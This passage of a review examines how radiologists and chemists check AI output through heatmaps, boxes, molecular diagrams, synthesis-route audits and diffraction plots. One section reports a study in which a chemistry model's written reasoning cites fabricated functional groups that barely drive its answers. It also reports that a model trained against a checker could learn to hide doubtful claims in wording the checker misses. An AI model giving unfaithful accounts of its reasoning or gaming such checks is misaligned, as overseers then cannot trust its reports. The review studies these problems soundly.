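This test was crude because it counted colour anywhere in the chest as plausible, and a radiologist would notice colour over the wrong part of a lung. But finer checks would also produce errors. Chapagai and colleagues compared the hottest point of each map with radiologists' outlines of the lesions. At Stanford, the hottest point fell outside the outline for about 31% of the findings that the same classifier had correctly flagged. A reader who rejected every finding with a misplaced hot spot would therefore wrongly reject about 31% of these correct findings.

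Heatmaps have helped human readers in some experiments. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) cites one by Senoner and colleagues, in which radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with heatmaps than with the AI's output alone. They were also more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a smaller effect among 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the AI's prediction and to 88.5% with a heatmap as well, but the second gain was not significant. A scoping review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found 13 studies of how explanations affected performance, of which five reported an improvement,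 six no effect and two a decline.

Fok and Weld's argument about verification may explain some of this disagreement. A lung lesion is visible in a particular place, so a radiologist can check for one beneath the coloured patch. The diagnoses in Jabbour's cases also depended on symptoms and laboratory results, so a coloured patch on an X-ray was not enough to verify them.

Doctors' preferences are a poor guide to which display helps them catch AI errors. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) reports a survey of 33 physicians. A box combined with a written report scored best for understandability, completeness, speed and applicability, but across all the displays, half of the participants trusted false diagnoses.

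### The same advice with and without a box

Few experiments change the display while keeping the AI's advice the same. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) did so in a small pilot, *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*. Five radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions and decided which patients needed a follow-up scan for possible lung cancer. The first session had no AI. In the other three, a sham AI labelled each image "normal" or "abnormal", using the same labels each time. It wrongly labelled four cancers normal and eight healthy patients abnormal. In the last session, it also drew a box around the suspicious region.

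| Session | Cancers missed, among the 4 the AI called normal | Needless follow-ups, among the 8 healthy patients it called abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Label, which radiologists believed would stay on record | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Label, which they believed would be deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Label on record, plus box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The box appears to have helped most with the cancers the AI missed, even though radiologists never saw a box on those four images, because the AI drew boxes only on images it called abnormal. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes saved effort on other images and left more attention for these. But the box session always came last, on the radiologists' fourth reading of the images, so practice could explain the result equally well. With five readers and four cancers, the improvement from 33.0% to 20.7% amounts to only two or three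 readings out of 20.

On the eight healthy patients, the radiologists could look inside the box and see whether anything was there, but the box made no significant difference to their errors. It did help them when the AI had correctly found a cancer. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, also found a benefit from correct advice with the relevant area marked, but the gain for radiologists was not significant.

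In a larger and more recent study, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 radiologists 20 cases to diagnose. One group worked alone. The others received written advice about the scans from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, as a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five diagnoses with reasons, or step-by-step reasoning. The group with step-by-step reasoning was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the group without AI.

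The ranked list did the most harm when the AI was wrong, even though doctors use such lists to keep alternatives in mind. Radiologists adopted a wrong first-listed diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was sound, compared with 25% to 31% for a wrong single diagnosis and 30% for one with step-by-step reasoning. However, GPT-4 was also less accurate in this format. Its first answer was wrong in seven of the 20 cases, against five for the single diagnosis and four for step-by-step reasoning. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant. That restriction also removed cases in which advice could have made the most difference, so it remains unclear how much the format itself matters.

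### Where readers look

A correct mark helps a reader find a lesion faster, which leaves more time to examine it. But the reader may then spend less time on the rest of the image, or assume the AI has cleared the unmarked areas. Researchers have tested this by tracking readers' eyes.

In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), Gommers, Verboom and colleagues had 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms with and without AI. With AI, the radiologists looked at lesions for 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4, and their gaze covered 9.5% of the breast instead of 11.1%. They took about the same time overall and were better at telling cancers from healthy tissue. They did search less of the image, which is the concern about AI marks, but the change was worthwhile with an AI that was usually right.

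Results differed for chest X-rays in a pilot study by Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*. When a box correctly marked a lesion, three radiologists found it 1.3 seconds sooner than without boxes, and their gaze then covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs. They also took 4.9 seconds longer per image. All three read the images with boxes first and without them at least two weeks later, so familiarity may have made the second reading quicker and less thorough. The gaze analysis excluded images with wrong or missing boxes, where any narrowing of their search would matter most.

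In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten experienced readers from Britain's breast screening programme read 60 mammograms, then read them again six weeks later with a commercial AI. Of the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the median reader caught 71% without AI and 39% with it. Readers also fixed their gaze on fewer points with the AI, 0.44 per second instead of 0.47.

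Over a 25-second reading, that change in gaze amounts to less than one fixation, which seems too little to explain so many missed cancers. Readers may have looked elsewhere in the breast, which an average rate would not show, or they may have looked at the cancer and judged it harmless because the AI had not marked it. If the second explanation is right, getting readers to search the whole image will solve only part of the problem.

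With the AI, the readers' median rate of correct clearance rose from 21% to 39% for 14 healthy women whom it had wrongly marked. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one such mammogram, on which the AI had outlined three regions with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something suspicious when they worked alone, but only two did so with the AI. The low scores may have reassured them, countering an error that the outlines alone would have encouraged. The readers had also seen the images before, which could have helped.

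Marks take time to check. In the same experiment, median reading time rose from 25 seconds for mammograms with no marks to 34 seconds for those with four or more. A developer could make the AI mark more regions so that it misses fewer cancers, but readers would then have more marks to dismiss.

### Who judges first

If the AI's marks, or their absence, influence readers, one remedy is to hide the advice until readers have made their own judgement. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's advice together with the image. The other eight recorded their own answers before seeing the advice and could then revise them.

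Radiologists who judged before seeing the AI's advice were slightly more independent of it. On findings about which specialists usually agree, they were 66% accurate when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for those who saw its advice immediately. When the AI was right, they were 94% accurate, compared with 96%. These differences could be due to chance. If they are real, showing the advice immediately produces more correct answers overall whenever the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time, and this AI was right on 94% of all findings. A hospital might still prefer to have radiologists judge first if the AI's rare errors are especially dangerous.

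The radiologists who judged first hardly used the advice. They changed 70 of 10,560 answers, which was about 5% of the answers where they had disagreed with the AI. The extra step did not slow them down, as both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image.

The display itself also swayed the radiologists. It showed the AI's confidence in each finding as a percentage and added a red triangle at 60% or above. Radiologists who saw the advice immediately reported 48% of findings rated 60% to 65%, but only 20% of those rated 55% to 59%. For those who made their own judgment first, the figures were 40% and 25%. A few points of confidence can hardly justify a jump from 20% to 48%, so the triangle probably caused much of it. Removing the triangle but keeping the percentage might reduce overreliance without withholding any information.

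Many radiologists would like to judge an image before they see the AI's marks. Those interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* wanted to form their own impression and then switch the heatmap on and off over the original image. Pesapane advises trainees to do the same. According to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, Gommers and colleagues are now comparing AI support that appears immediately with support that appears only on request.

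### How far experience protects readers

When the suggested category was wrong, the most experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study were about 26 percentage points more accurate than the least experienced, but they still misgraded more than half of the mammograms.

False AI marks on brain scans misled inexperienced readers more than experienced ones. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports how nine readers rated scans on which an AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel. Inexperienced readers called 63.3% of these scans unremarkable without the AI and 23.3% with it. The share fell from 60.0% to 46.7% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% among very experienced readers. Each group made only 30 readings in each condition.

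Taib's readers had a median of 14 years' experience, and they too resisted false marks but missed cancers that the AI had not marked. The radiologist Paola Clauser points out the same contrast in an editorial quoted in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026). Experience probably helps more with false marks than with missing ones because a reader can examine and reject a specific mark, but has to find an unmarked lesion before judging it.

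Individual habits can matter as much as experience. Matsumoto's boxes missed a nodule on 12 chest X-rays. One radiologist read two of these correctly with the boxes displayed and eight correctly without them. The other two radiologists did slightly better with the boxes displayed.

Experts can also doubt an AI too much. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* describes a large screening trial led by Karin Dembrower. Radiologists in the trial were less likely to recall women for further tests when the AI had flagged the mammogram than when fellow radiologists had. Her team warns that screening programmes may therefore miss cancers that the AI has found.

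## Molecular diagrams and synthesis routes

A molecule that an AI proposes may exist only as a string of characters in its answer, whereas a mammogram exists before any AI reads it. Ordinary chemistry software can turn that string into a drawing by fixed rules, so the AI determines which molecule is drawn but not how the drawing looks. A chemist can therefore use the drawing to check whether the AI's statements match the molecule it proposed. To check whether the answer is right, the chemist needs more information, such as a measurement, a published precedent or knowledge of how the molecule will react.

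### Names, strings and drawings

A structural diagram uses letters for atoms and lines for bonds. Chemists leave out most hydrogen atoms and usually mark a carbon atom only by a corner or the end of a line. A systematic name spells out the same structure in words, following international rules. The third common form, SMILES, is a line of text that computers handle easily. It follows the molecule from atom to atom, with parentheses around branches and numbers where a ring closes (Runcie, Imrie and Deane, 2026, *Molecular Representations for Large Language Models*).

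Alanine, one of the amino acids in proteins, exists in two mirror-image forms. They have the same atoms and the same bonds, but like a left and a right glove, neither can be rotated into the other.

| | Form found in proteins | Mirror image |
|---|---|---|
| Systematic name | (2S)-2-aminopropanoic acid | (2R)-2-aminopropanoic acid |
| SMILES | `C[C@H](N)C(=O)O` | `C[C@@H](N)C(=O)O` |
| Diagram, with the acid group on the right and the nitrogen on top | Hashed wedge to the nitrogen | Solid wedge to the nitrogen |

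In the string, the first C is a carbon atom whose three hydrogens are not written out, the part in square brackets is the central carbon, N is a nitrogen branching off it, and C(=O)O is the acid group. @ means that the hydrogen, the nitrogen and the acid group run anticlockwise around the central carbon when seen from the first carbon, and @@ means that they run clockwise. In the diagram, a solid wedge is a bond pointing towards the reader, and a hashed wedge is a bond pointing away.

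The two forms differ by one character in the string, one letter in the name and one wedge in the drawing. A chemist will probably notice the wedge first, but comparing any one of these marks on its own can mislead. The string `C[C@@H](C(=O)O)N` has two @ signs and still describes the form found in proteins, because it lists the last two groups in the opposite order. Turning a drawing over also changes the wedge without changing the molecule. So a changed wedge reliably indicates a different form only if both drawings have the same layout.

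*ViCoR* (Yuan, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that corrects AI readings of molecules printed in journals. The software redraws the AI's reading with every atom where it was in the source image and puts the two pictures side by side. A second AI model looks for differences and uses numbers on the atoms to identify which atom to change. On two sets of journal images, the share of molecules read exactly right rose from 73.5% to 88.3% and from 61.8% to 84.3%. The checker was a model trained for the job, so these gains don't measure what a person would catch. But a matching layout should help people too, since they would not have to rotate a molecule in their heads before comparing it.

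A chemist can catch some false statements without any comparison. An amide has a nitrogen atom bonded to a carbon that is also double-bonded to oxygen. If an assistant says that a molecule contains an amide and the diagram has no nitrogen, the chemist can reject the claim at a glance. A nitrogen alone doesn't confirm the claim. Alanine has a nitrogen and a carbon double-bonded to oxygen, but the nitrogen is attached to a different carbon, so there is no amide. A diagram shows this directly, while a reader of the SMILES string has to work out where each branch begins and ends.

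In *MolErr2Fix*, Wu, Ye and colleagues (2025) sorted the errors AI models make when they describe molecules in prose. Chemists compared descriptions of 525 molecules with the structures and marked 1,193 errors, with at least two experts checking each one. About 56% concerned features a diagram can show: the groups present, the number of atoms or units, the position of a group, and the three-dimensional arrangement. The other 44% put the molecule in the wrong chemical class or named the wrong parent compound, errors a reader can recognise only by also knowing how chemists classify and derive compounds. The models date from 2025 or earlier and the team set out to collect faulty descriptions, so the figures indicate which kinds of error a diagram might expose but not how often current models make them.

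An assistant may also name one molecule in its summary and give the string for another. When Runcie and colleagues asked GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, to convert systematic names into SMILES, it produced exactly the right molecule 43.7% of the time, and 71.0% when it could write a plain list of atoms and bonds instead. They ran the model at a low reasoning setting and left out molecules with mirror-image forms, so neither figure applies to alanine or to newer models. Any chemist can use the check they used to score names, which is to convert the name into a structure with software and compare it with the string. If the two disagree, at least one is wrong, but even if they agree, the assistant may have chosen the wrong molecule for both.

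### Checking a drawing against a spectrum

Chemists faced a version of this problem long before AI, because they can't see whether the molecule they meant to make is the one in the flask. Kozma's *Material and Social Affordances of Multiple Representations for Science Understanding* describes a 2000 study in which he, Chin, Russell and Marx spent 64 hours observing and interviewing chemists in a pharmaceutical and a university laboratory. The chemists drew structures on flasks, vials, whiteboards and the glass fronts of fume hoods, and kept stacks of instrument printouts nearby.

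In one episode, Tom, a doctoral student, ran a two-step reaction and had to show his laboratory director, David, what it had produced. He had measured the product by nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which gives a graph of peaks whose positions depend on how each atom is bonded and what surrounds it. Some features were easy to read, but the sample could have contained two compounds with the same atoms in different arrangements, and David at first thought it did.

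Tom argued that it was only one. David then drew the structure Tom had in mind, remarking "I got to write it out to think about it". He asked where in the spectrum each of its groups should appear. They matched peaks to groups, and Tom looked up one peak's position in a reference book. By the end, David accepted Tom's interpretation.

The two chemists drew the structure first, as a hypothesis, and each group in it implied a peak, so they knew which peaks to look for. The spectrum was independent of the drawing and could have contradicted it. An AI's proposed structure can also serve as a hypothesis, provided the spectrum comes from the instrument. Materials scientists do something similar with diffraction patterns.

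Kozma calls this a social and rhetorical process in which the chemists build an argument together, so their agreement doesn't prove they were right. His team described how chemists check their products but didn't count the errors the chemists caught or missed. The method also depends on skill, because a chemist has to be able to predict the peaks from the drawing to compare the two.

Students often lack that skill. In an earlier experiment, Kozma and Russell gave 11 experts and 10 college students 14 displays of chemical events (equations, graphs, animations and videos) to sort into groups. The experts combined three or four of these forms in a group and named the groups after ideas such as collision theory. The students combined only one or two forms and chose labels such as "molecules moving about". They were also worse at turning one form into another, such as an animation into a graph.

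Kozma watched pairs of students in an organic chemistry course and found that they made little use of diagrams at the laboratory bench. Michalchik, Rosenquist and colleagues report in *Representational Resources for Constructing Shared Understandings in the High School Chemistry Classroom* that the students talked mostly about equipment and procedure, and hardly at all about the molecules they were making. The paper also cites earlier work in which students became good at manipulating chemical symbols but treated them as mathematical puzzles.

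Students in these studies were never asked directly what a diagram leaves out, so the studies measure awareness of its limits only indirectly. The results still suggest that a novice overseeing an AI would tend to judge a structure by how it looks. The novice might notice a missing nitrogen but would have trouble using a spectrum to challenge a tidy drawing of the wrong compound.

### False reasons for correct molecules

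Chemical reasoning models write out a chain of thought before giving a molecule, and a chemist may accept the answer because of the written steps. In *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad* (July 2026), Li, Ren and colleagues tested whether the steps are true. They ran four openly available models on twelve tasks, such as finding the molecule that fits a written description or working out the starting materials for a product.

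Their program split each response into the reasoning and the final molecule, then picked out every functional group the reasoning named. A functional group is a small cluster of atoms, such as an amide or a carboxylic acid, that gives a molecule characteristic behaviour. The program searched for each group in the task's input, the model's answer and, where there was one, the reference answer. If the group was in none of them, the program counted the claim as fabricated.

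A chemist on the team, who did not know which model had made each claim or how the program had judged it, confirmed that the program had extracted 249 of 257 claims correctly. Nobody counted the claims it missed, so the results cover only statements about groups in wording the program recognised. They exclude arguments about mechanism and anything else that can't be settled from a structure.

One of the models, Chem-R, answered 3,300 description tasks, and its reasoning named at least one fabricated group in 35% of its responses. In one case it reasoned about nitrogen atoms and then returned the right molecule, which contains no nitrogen. The reported shares for correct answers, and the remainders they imply for wrong ones, are as follows.

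| Chem-R's answer | No fabricated group found | At least one fabricated group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly correct | 28% | 13% | 41% |
| Wrong | 37% | 22% | 59% |

About 31% of the exactly correct answers had a fabricated group in their reasoning, compared with about 37% of the wrong ones. An overseer who rejected every answer with a fabricated group would therefore have a hit rate of 37% and a false-alarm rate of 31%, which gives a d′ of about 0.16, hardly better than guessing. Although checking claims against the structure is an excellent way to find false claims, it does very little to show which of this model's molecules are wrong.

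Li and colleagues then investigated how a model can give false reasons and still be right. They took 4,950 correct Chem-R responses, replaced the functional groups named in the reasoning with wrong ones, and had the model write its answer again. Only 7% of the answers became wrong, compared with 2.3% when they swapped in synonyms instead.

Altering the question had a much larger effect than altering the reasoning. In the 669 responses for which the team had both results, changing a functional group in the question spoiled 41.3% of the answers, while changing the groups in the reasoning spoiled 5.1%. Across the models and tasks the team compared, changes to the question spoiled 16% to 78% of answers, and changes to the reasoning spoiled 1% to 11%. The models evidently took their information about functional groups mainly from the question, regardless of what they then wrote in their reasoning.

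The reasoning still affected some answers. Replacing all of it with reasoning about a different molecule changed about 30% of the correct ones. Chem-R often drafted fragments of SMILES while reasoning, and these affected its answers more than its prose did. Among correct answers with such a draft, substituting a valid but wrong structure made 11.4% wrong, compared with 5.7% for changing the group names. Another model, ChemDFM-R, seldom drafted any SMILES and seemed to rely more on names and positions.

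The part of the reasoning that chemists can read most easily had the least influence on the answer, which makes oversight harder. Software could make the more influential part readable by drawing the SMILES fragments as diagrams. But even the fragments affected only a minority of answers, so a chemist who found nothing wrong with them would still have to check the final molecule.

The team also trained a version of Chem-R that earned credit for a correct answer only if the program found no fabricated group in the reasoning. The share of claimed groups that were fabricated fell from 22.6% to 4.3%, with no measurable loss in accuracy. The new model also wrote its complete answer in the reasoning in 22% of responses, up from 14%. Li and colleagues suspect that the model takes a shortcut by settling on a structure early and then describing it correctly. Its statements would then be true, but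 they would no longer be the steps by which it reached the answer.

That result, from a single training run, bears on manipulation because the same program judged the training and measured the improvement, and it recognises only a fixed vocabulary. A model trained this way could in principle learn to put doubtful claims in words the program doesn't check. Li and colleagues did not report this happening, but passing the program's checks doesn't show a chemist that the unchecked parts of the reasoning are equally sound.

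### Colouring the atoms

Another way to explain a prediction is to colour each atom in the diagram by how much it contributed to the result, like a heatmap on an X-ray. Suppose a model predicts that a compound will damage DNA, and the colouring highlights a nitro group (a nitrogen with two oxygens), which chemists know as a common warning sign. The chemist can see that the group is there and that it makes sense as a basis for the prediction.

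But that does not verify the prediction. Many compounds with the same group may be harmless because of something elsewhere in the molecule, and the colours can't show whether this is one of them. Even if the diagram is accurate, the colours are part of the assistant's own account, and a reader could easily trust them too much because they appear on the diagram.

The colours may not even describe the model correctly. Li and colleagues used a related method to score the words and SMILES fragments in a model's reasoning by how sensitive the answer was to each. They treated high-scoring items only as candidates, then altered the text to see whether the answer changed. The two methods agreed fairly well about Chem-R's SMILES drafts, but the scores could not cleanly isolate the cues that ChemDFM-R used. The equivalent test for a coloured atom would be to replace it and run the prediction again.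 If the prediction barely changes, the colour was misleading. If it changes a great deal, the chemist has learned that the model relies on that atom, but not whether the model is right.

Colouring seems most useful for catching a model that relies on something irrelevant, such as a part of the molecule that chemists know doesn't affect the property in question. None of the chemistry studies described here showed coloured atoms to chemists and counted the errors they caught. Heatmaps have had mixed results among doctors, which is a reason not to assume that colouring would help chemists.

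### Valid drawings of reactions that fail

Retrosynthesis means planning a synthesis backwards. The chemist or software starts with the molecule to be made, picks a bond to break and identifies simpler molecules that could react to form it, then repeats this until every starting material can be bought. The resulting route is usually shown as a series of structural diagrams joined by arrows. A reaction in the route can fail even if every molecule shown is valid and every atom in the product comes from the starting materials.

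*SureRoute* (Zhou, Chen et al., 2026) gives an example in which the target molecule has an acid group next to an ether, an oxygen that links two carbon groups. The obvious plan is to make the ether last, by joining an oxygen on one molecule to a carbon on another. This produces an ester instead of the ether, although the drawing balances and looks like a textbook reaction. The molecule with the oxygen also has the acid group, which is more acidic and reacts first under the basic conditions that the plan requires. The published route makes the ether while the acid group is masked, then unmasks the acid group at the end.

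All seven specialised planning programs that Zhou and colleagues tested ranked the faulty plan first, and so did two of the three general language models. The third, Claude Opus 4.8, suggested a route that would work but was not the published one. A benchmark that accepts only the published route would mark that suggestion wrong along with the faulty plan, so an overseer can't treat the published route as the only correct answer.

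In a second example, the plan starts from a molecule with two chlorine atoms and uses a reaction that is supposed to replace one of them. The reaction tends to replace the other, so the product has the right atoms joined in the wrong place. All seven programs and Claude Opus 4.8 ranked this plan first. Agreement among several systems evidently gives little protection when they all miss the same kind of error.

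The diagram is a good place for chemists to start looking for such errors because it shows both chlorines and both groups that could react. It doesn't show which one reacts faster, which depends on conditions such as temperature, solvent and base. Those conditions may be given in a few words above the arrow or left out. Readers need to know the relevant chemistry to recognize from the drawing that there is a competition, and without that knowledge the reaction will look correct to them.

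Zhou and colleagues had chemists inspect each system's first suggestion for 350 molecules from industrial projects. Between 14% and 20% of the specialised programs' suggestions had a competing site or no plausible mechanism. The rates were 18.9% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 27.4% for both GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4, compared with 4.6% for SureRoute, which screens routes with a set of chemical rules. The chemists work for XtalPi, which makes SureRoute. The company also reports that reordering suggestions with its rules cut nearly every system's rate to below 1%, but that figure counts only the problems the rules can detect, so it doesn't show how many of the remaining routes would work.

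### How chemists judged AI routes

In *Trustworthy Retrosynthesis*, Sadowski, Radusinović and colleagues (2025) wrote a protocol for chemists with doctoral-level training to evaluate RetroTrim, a planning system made by their company, Molecule.one. The chemists checked each reaction for seven kinds of problem, some of which are easier to see in a drawing than others.

| Problem | What the chemist asks | What the drawing offers |
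|---|---|---|
| Reactants mismatch | Do the product's atoms come from the starting materials? | The mismatch itself |
| Unstable | Could anyone isolate this molecule? | A suspicious group, to a reader who knows it |
| "Magic" | Is there any plausible mechanism? | Only the start and the finish |
| One pot | Could several changes happen in one vessel? | The number of changes |
| Reactivity | Would these molecules react at all? | Features that may hinder the reaction |
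| Incompatible groups | Would another group react first? | The other group, but not its speed |
| Selectivity | Would the reaction happen at the right site? | The possible sites, but not the preferred one |

The chemists then rated each reaction as a safe bet, worthwhile, "rather not" or nonsense. A route took the rating of its worst reaction, since one impossible step makes the whole route unusable. The chemists labelled more than 4,500 reactions this way, and also judged the first route that each of several systems proposed for 32 new drug-like molecules. RetroTrim was the only complete system compared that proposed no routes rated nonsense, partly because it declined to give a route for some molecules.

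The protocol makes a chemist's objection specific enough for a colleague to dispute, but it is slow. In one reaction that the chemists rejected, the drawing showed one ring system becoming another through no familiar type of reaction, and extensive searches of reaction databases found no precedent. Sadowski and colleagues estimate that making such a step work would typically take a research programme of several months. An overseer can't spend that long settling a doubt, so in practice the verdict depends on judgement and precedent.

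Sadowski and colleagues don't report how often two chemists gave the same reaction the same rating. That omission matters most for the middle ratings. They point to a stricter earlier study by Segler, Preuss and Waller, in which neither the chemists nor the people running the test knew which routes came from a computer. The chemists found the computer's routes as good as published ones or preferred them. But the test covered only nine molecules and recorded preferences, and a chemist can prefer a route that contains a serious error.

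*DeepRetro* (Sathyanarayana, Hiremath and colleagues, 2025) combines a language model with a conventional planning program and an interface that draws the route. While the system is still planning, chemists can edit a structure in the drawing, add a protecting group (a temporary mask for a part of the molecule that would otherwise react) or have the system redo one part of the route. Automatic checks reject molecules with impossible bonds or unstable structures before the chemist sees them.

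The team tested the system on five complex molecules, and finding a good route took 6 to 14 runs. For one molecule, a chemist checked selected steps and manually corrected an error in the three-dimensional arrangement of atoms. For reserpine, a drug with several fused rings, a chemist decided where to put protecting groups and recommended a ring-forming step. For the antibiotic erythromycin B, the system could not produce the route until a chemist supplied a key intermediate.

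These contributions go beyond accepting or rejecting an answer, and they suggest that chemists can often repair a faulty route as well as spot it. But the five cases don't show what share of errors chemists catch, because nobody planted known errors or had other chemists look for any that remained. Sathyanarayana and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic checks still miss many unusual cases, and that one early mistake can spoil everything planned after it. Chemists who see only structures that have passed the checks may also trust them more than they should.

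*ReTRACE* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the newest of these systems, gives most of the checking to another AI. Ordinary software first confirms that a route's structures are readable and that it ends in the target molecule. A language model then judges each step. If it rejects any, the same model tries to defend those steps in a fresh session, and the route fails if that defence fails. With GPT-6.2 Astra planning the routes, the first-ranked route passed for 97.9% of 190 difficult molecules, compared with 65.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. A person reviewing all 190 of Astra's first-ranked routes would see about four that had failed these checks.

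Xie and colleagues compared the audit with the judgement of a researcher trained in synthetic chemistry, who reviewed 59 routes containing 274 steps. The two matched on 57 routes and 267 steps. Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.93 for the routes.

However, the reviewer could see the audit's verdict and reasons for every route. Seeing an AI's answer first tends to increase reliance on it, so some of this agreement may be deference. There was also only one reviewer, and the routes covered only six molecules. Xie and colleagues acknowledge these limits and call for blind reviews by several chemists. Until such reviews are done, the 97.9% is best read as the share of routes in which one AI found no fatal fault in another AI's work.

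The audit's rejections give a rough idea of what a careful reader could find in the drawings alone. The audit rejected 497 of 1,250 routes planned by GPT-5.6 Sol. In 22.9% of the rejected routes, carbon atoms appeared or vanished without explanation, which a chemist can find by counting. For example, one product had 18 carbons when the reaction should have kept all 19. In another 34.8%, the product had its atoms joined in the wrong way, such as a ring of six atoms where the reaction should have closed a ring of seven. A chemist can find these errors by following the atoms across the arrow. The remaining 42.3% had a reagent that could not make the change or a reaction with no known mechanism, and a chemist would need more than the drawing to find these errors.

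Chemists revised two of ReTRACE's routes before trying them in the laboratory. In the first, they saw that a free acid group would compete with the intended site in one step, much as in Zhou and colleagues' ether example, so they masked the acid. They also moved a late reaction to the beginning of the route, before the molecule became too crowded to react well. In the second, they kept most of the plan but changed some starting materials and protected a nitrogen. Both syntheses produced the target, which the team confirmed by NMR and mass spectrometry.

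The spectra are independent evidence that the chemists made the right compounds. Because the team used only the revised routes, the spectra don't show whether the original plans would have worked. The chemists' objections were well founded in known chemistry, but some of the steps they replaced might have worked, perhaps with a poor yield. Counting every replaced step as a caught error would assume that the reviewers raised no false alarms.

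### The same errors as diagrams and as text

None of these studies directly tested whether diagrams help chemists catch more AI errors, because none showed chemists the same errors both as diagrams and as text. Li and colleagues used a program to check claims and did not test chemists' decisions. Wu's chemists had both the description and the structure, and the people who judged routes had no comparison group that was given only prose. The amide example only makes a benefit from diagrams seem plausible.

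A fair version of that test would include false claims about structure, reactions that balance but fail, and enough correct answers to measure false alarms. The diagram would probably help a lot with the false claims about structure. With the failing reactions, it could help or hurt, because a drawing shows the competing sites clearly but also makes the route look finished. A written explanation of why one site reacts before another might prompt the reader to ask whether it does.

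## An autonomous materials laboratory and its diffraction patterns

An AI-planned synthesis is easier to check once someone has carried it out, because instruments can then measure the product. At the A-Lab, which the University of California, Berkeley runs with Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, robots make inorganic powders and software interprets the measurements. According to Chemistry World (2024), *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023, in *Nature*) reported that the laboratory had made 41 new compounds, out of 58 targets, in 17 days. Chemists elsewhere then examined the measurements and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials.

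### From a database entry to a "success"

The targets came from the Materials Project, a database of crystal structures with computed properties. According to the paper's current version, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, the team looked for compounds that were calculated to be stable, or very nearly so, and that were missing from the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), a standard catalogue of known crystals. They dropped any that appeared in a handbook or in a set of recipes that software had extracted from more than 24,000 papers. They then removed compounds that would react with air, which left 146, and picked the ones with readily available ingredients.

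For each target, machine-learning models trained on published recipes proposed up to five sets of ingredients and a heating temperature. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground up the product and put it in an X-ray diffractometer. If the target made up no more than half of the product, another program used the result to choose a new recipe. The laboratory tried 353 recipes in all, or about 21 a day.

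A diffractometer directs X-rays at a powder and records how strongly they scatter at each angle, producing a graph called a diffraction pattern. Atoms in a crystal lie in regular layers, and the scattered rays reinforce one another only at angles set by the spacing of those layers, so the pattern has sharp peaks. The positions of the peaks depend on the size and shape of the crystal's repeating unit, and their heights depend largely on which atoms sit where within it. The pattern of a mixture is the sum of its components' patterns.

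A neural network first identified the compounds in each sample. The team trained a separate one for each target, using simulated patterns of the target and of known compounds made from the same elements. A second program then tested the answer by Rietveld refinement. This method calculates the pattern that a proposed mixture should produce and adjusts quantities such as the atomic spacing and the share of each compound until the calculated pattern is as close as possible to the measured one. A common measure of the remaining mismatch is

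R_wp = √[ Σ w (measured − calculated)² / Σ w (measured)² ]

Each sum runs over all the measured angles, and w gives more weight to more precise readings. In the supplement to *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, the team explain that they trained the refinement program by rewarding it for lowering R_wp in as few steps as possible. The reward did not favour chemically sensible answers over ones that merely fitted closely. They trained the program on eight patterns from samples of one compound and tested it on three mixtures of two other compounds, which is very little preparation for targets that together contain 33 elements.

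### What a specialist sees in the plot

Chemists judge a refinement by looking at a plot. Dots show the measured pattern, a line shows the calculated one, tick marks show where each compound should have peaks, and a curve underneath shows the difference between the measured and calculated patterns. Because the measured pattern comes from the diffractometer and the rest is the software's interpretation, a reader can compare the interpretation with independent data.

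Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, argue that no value of R_wp can show by itself that a model is even roughly right. The formula does not take into account what causes a mismatch. The weight w is usually one divided by the measured count. Suppose that at one angle the instrument records 200 counts, half of them from a small peak that the model lacks. That point adds 100² / 200 = 50 to the numerator. At the top of a large peak with 10,000 counts, a calculated value that is 7% too low adds 700² / 10,000 = 49. The first mismatch may mean that the sample contains an unidentified compound or that the whole model is wrong, while the second may mean only that the software has the shape of the peak slightly wrong. A specialist can see the difference immediately, but the two mismatches have almost the same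 effect on R_wp.

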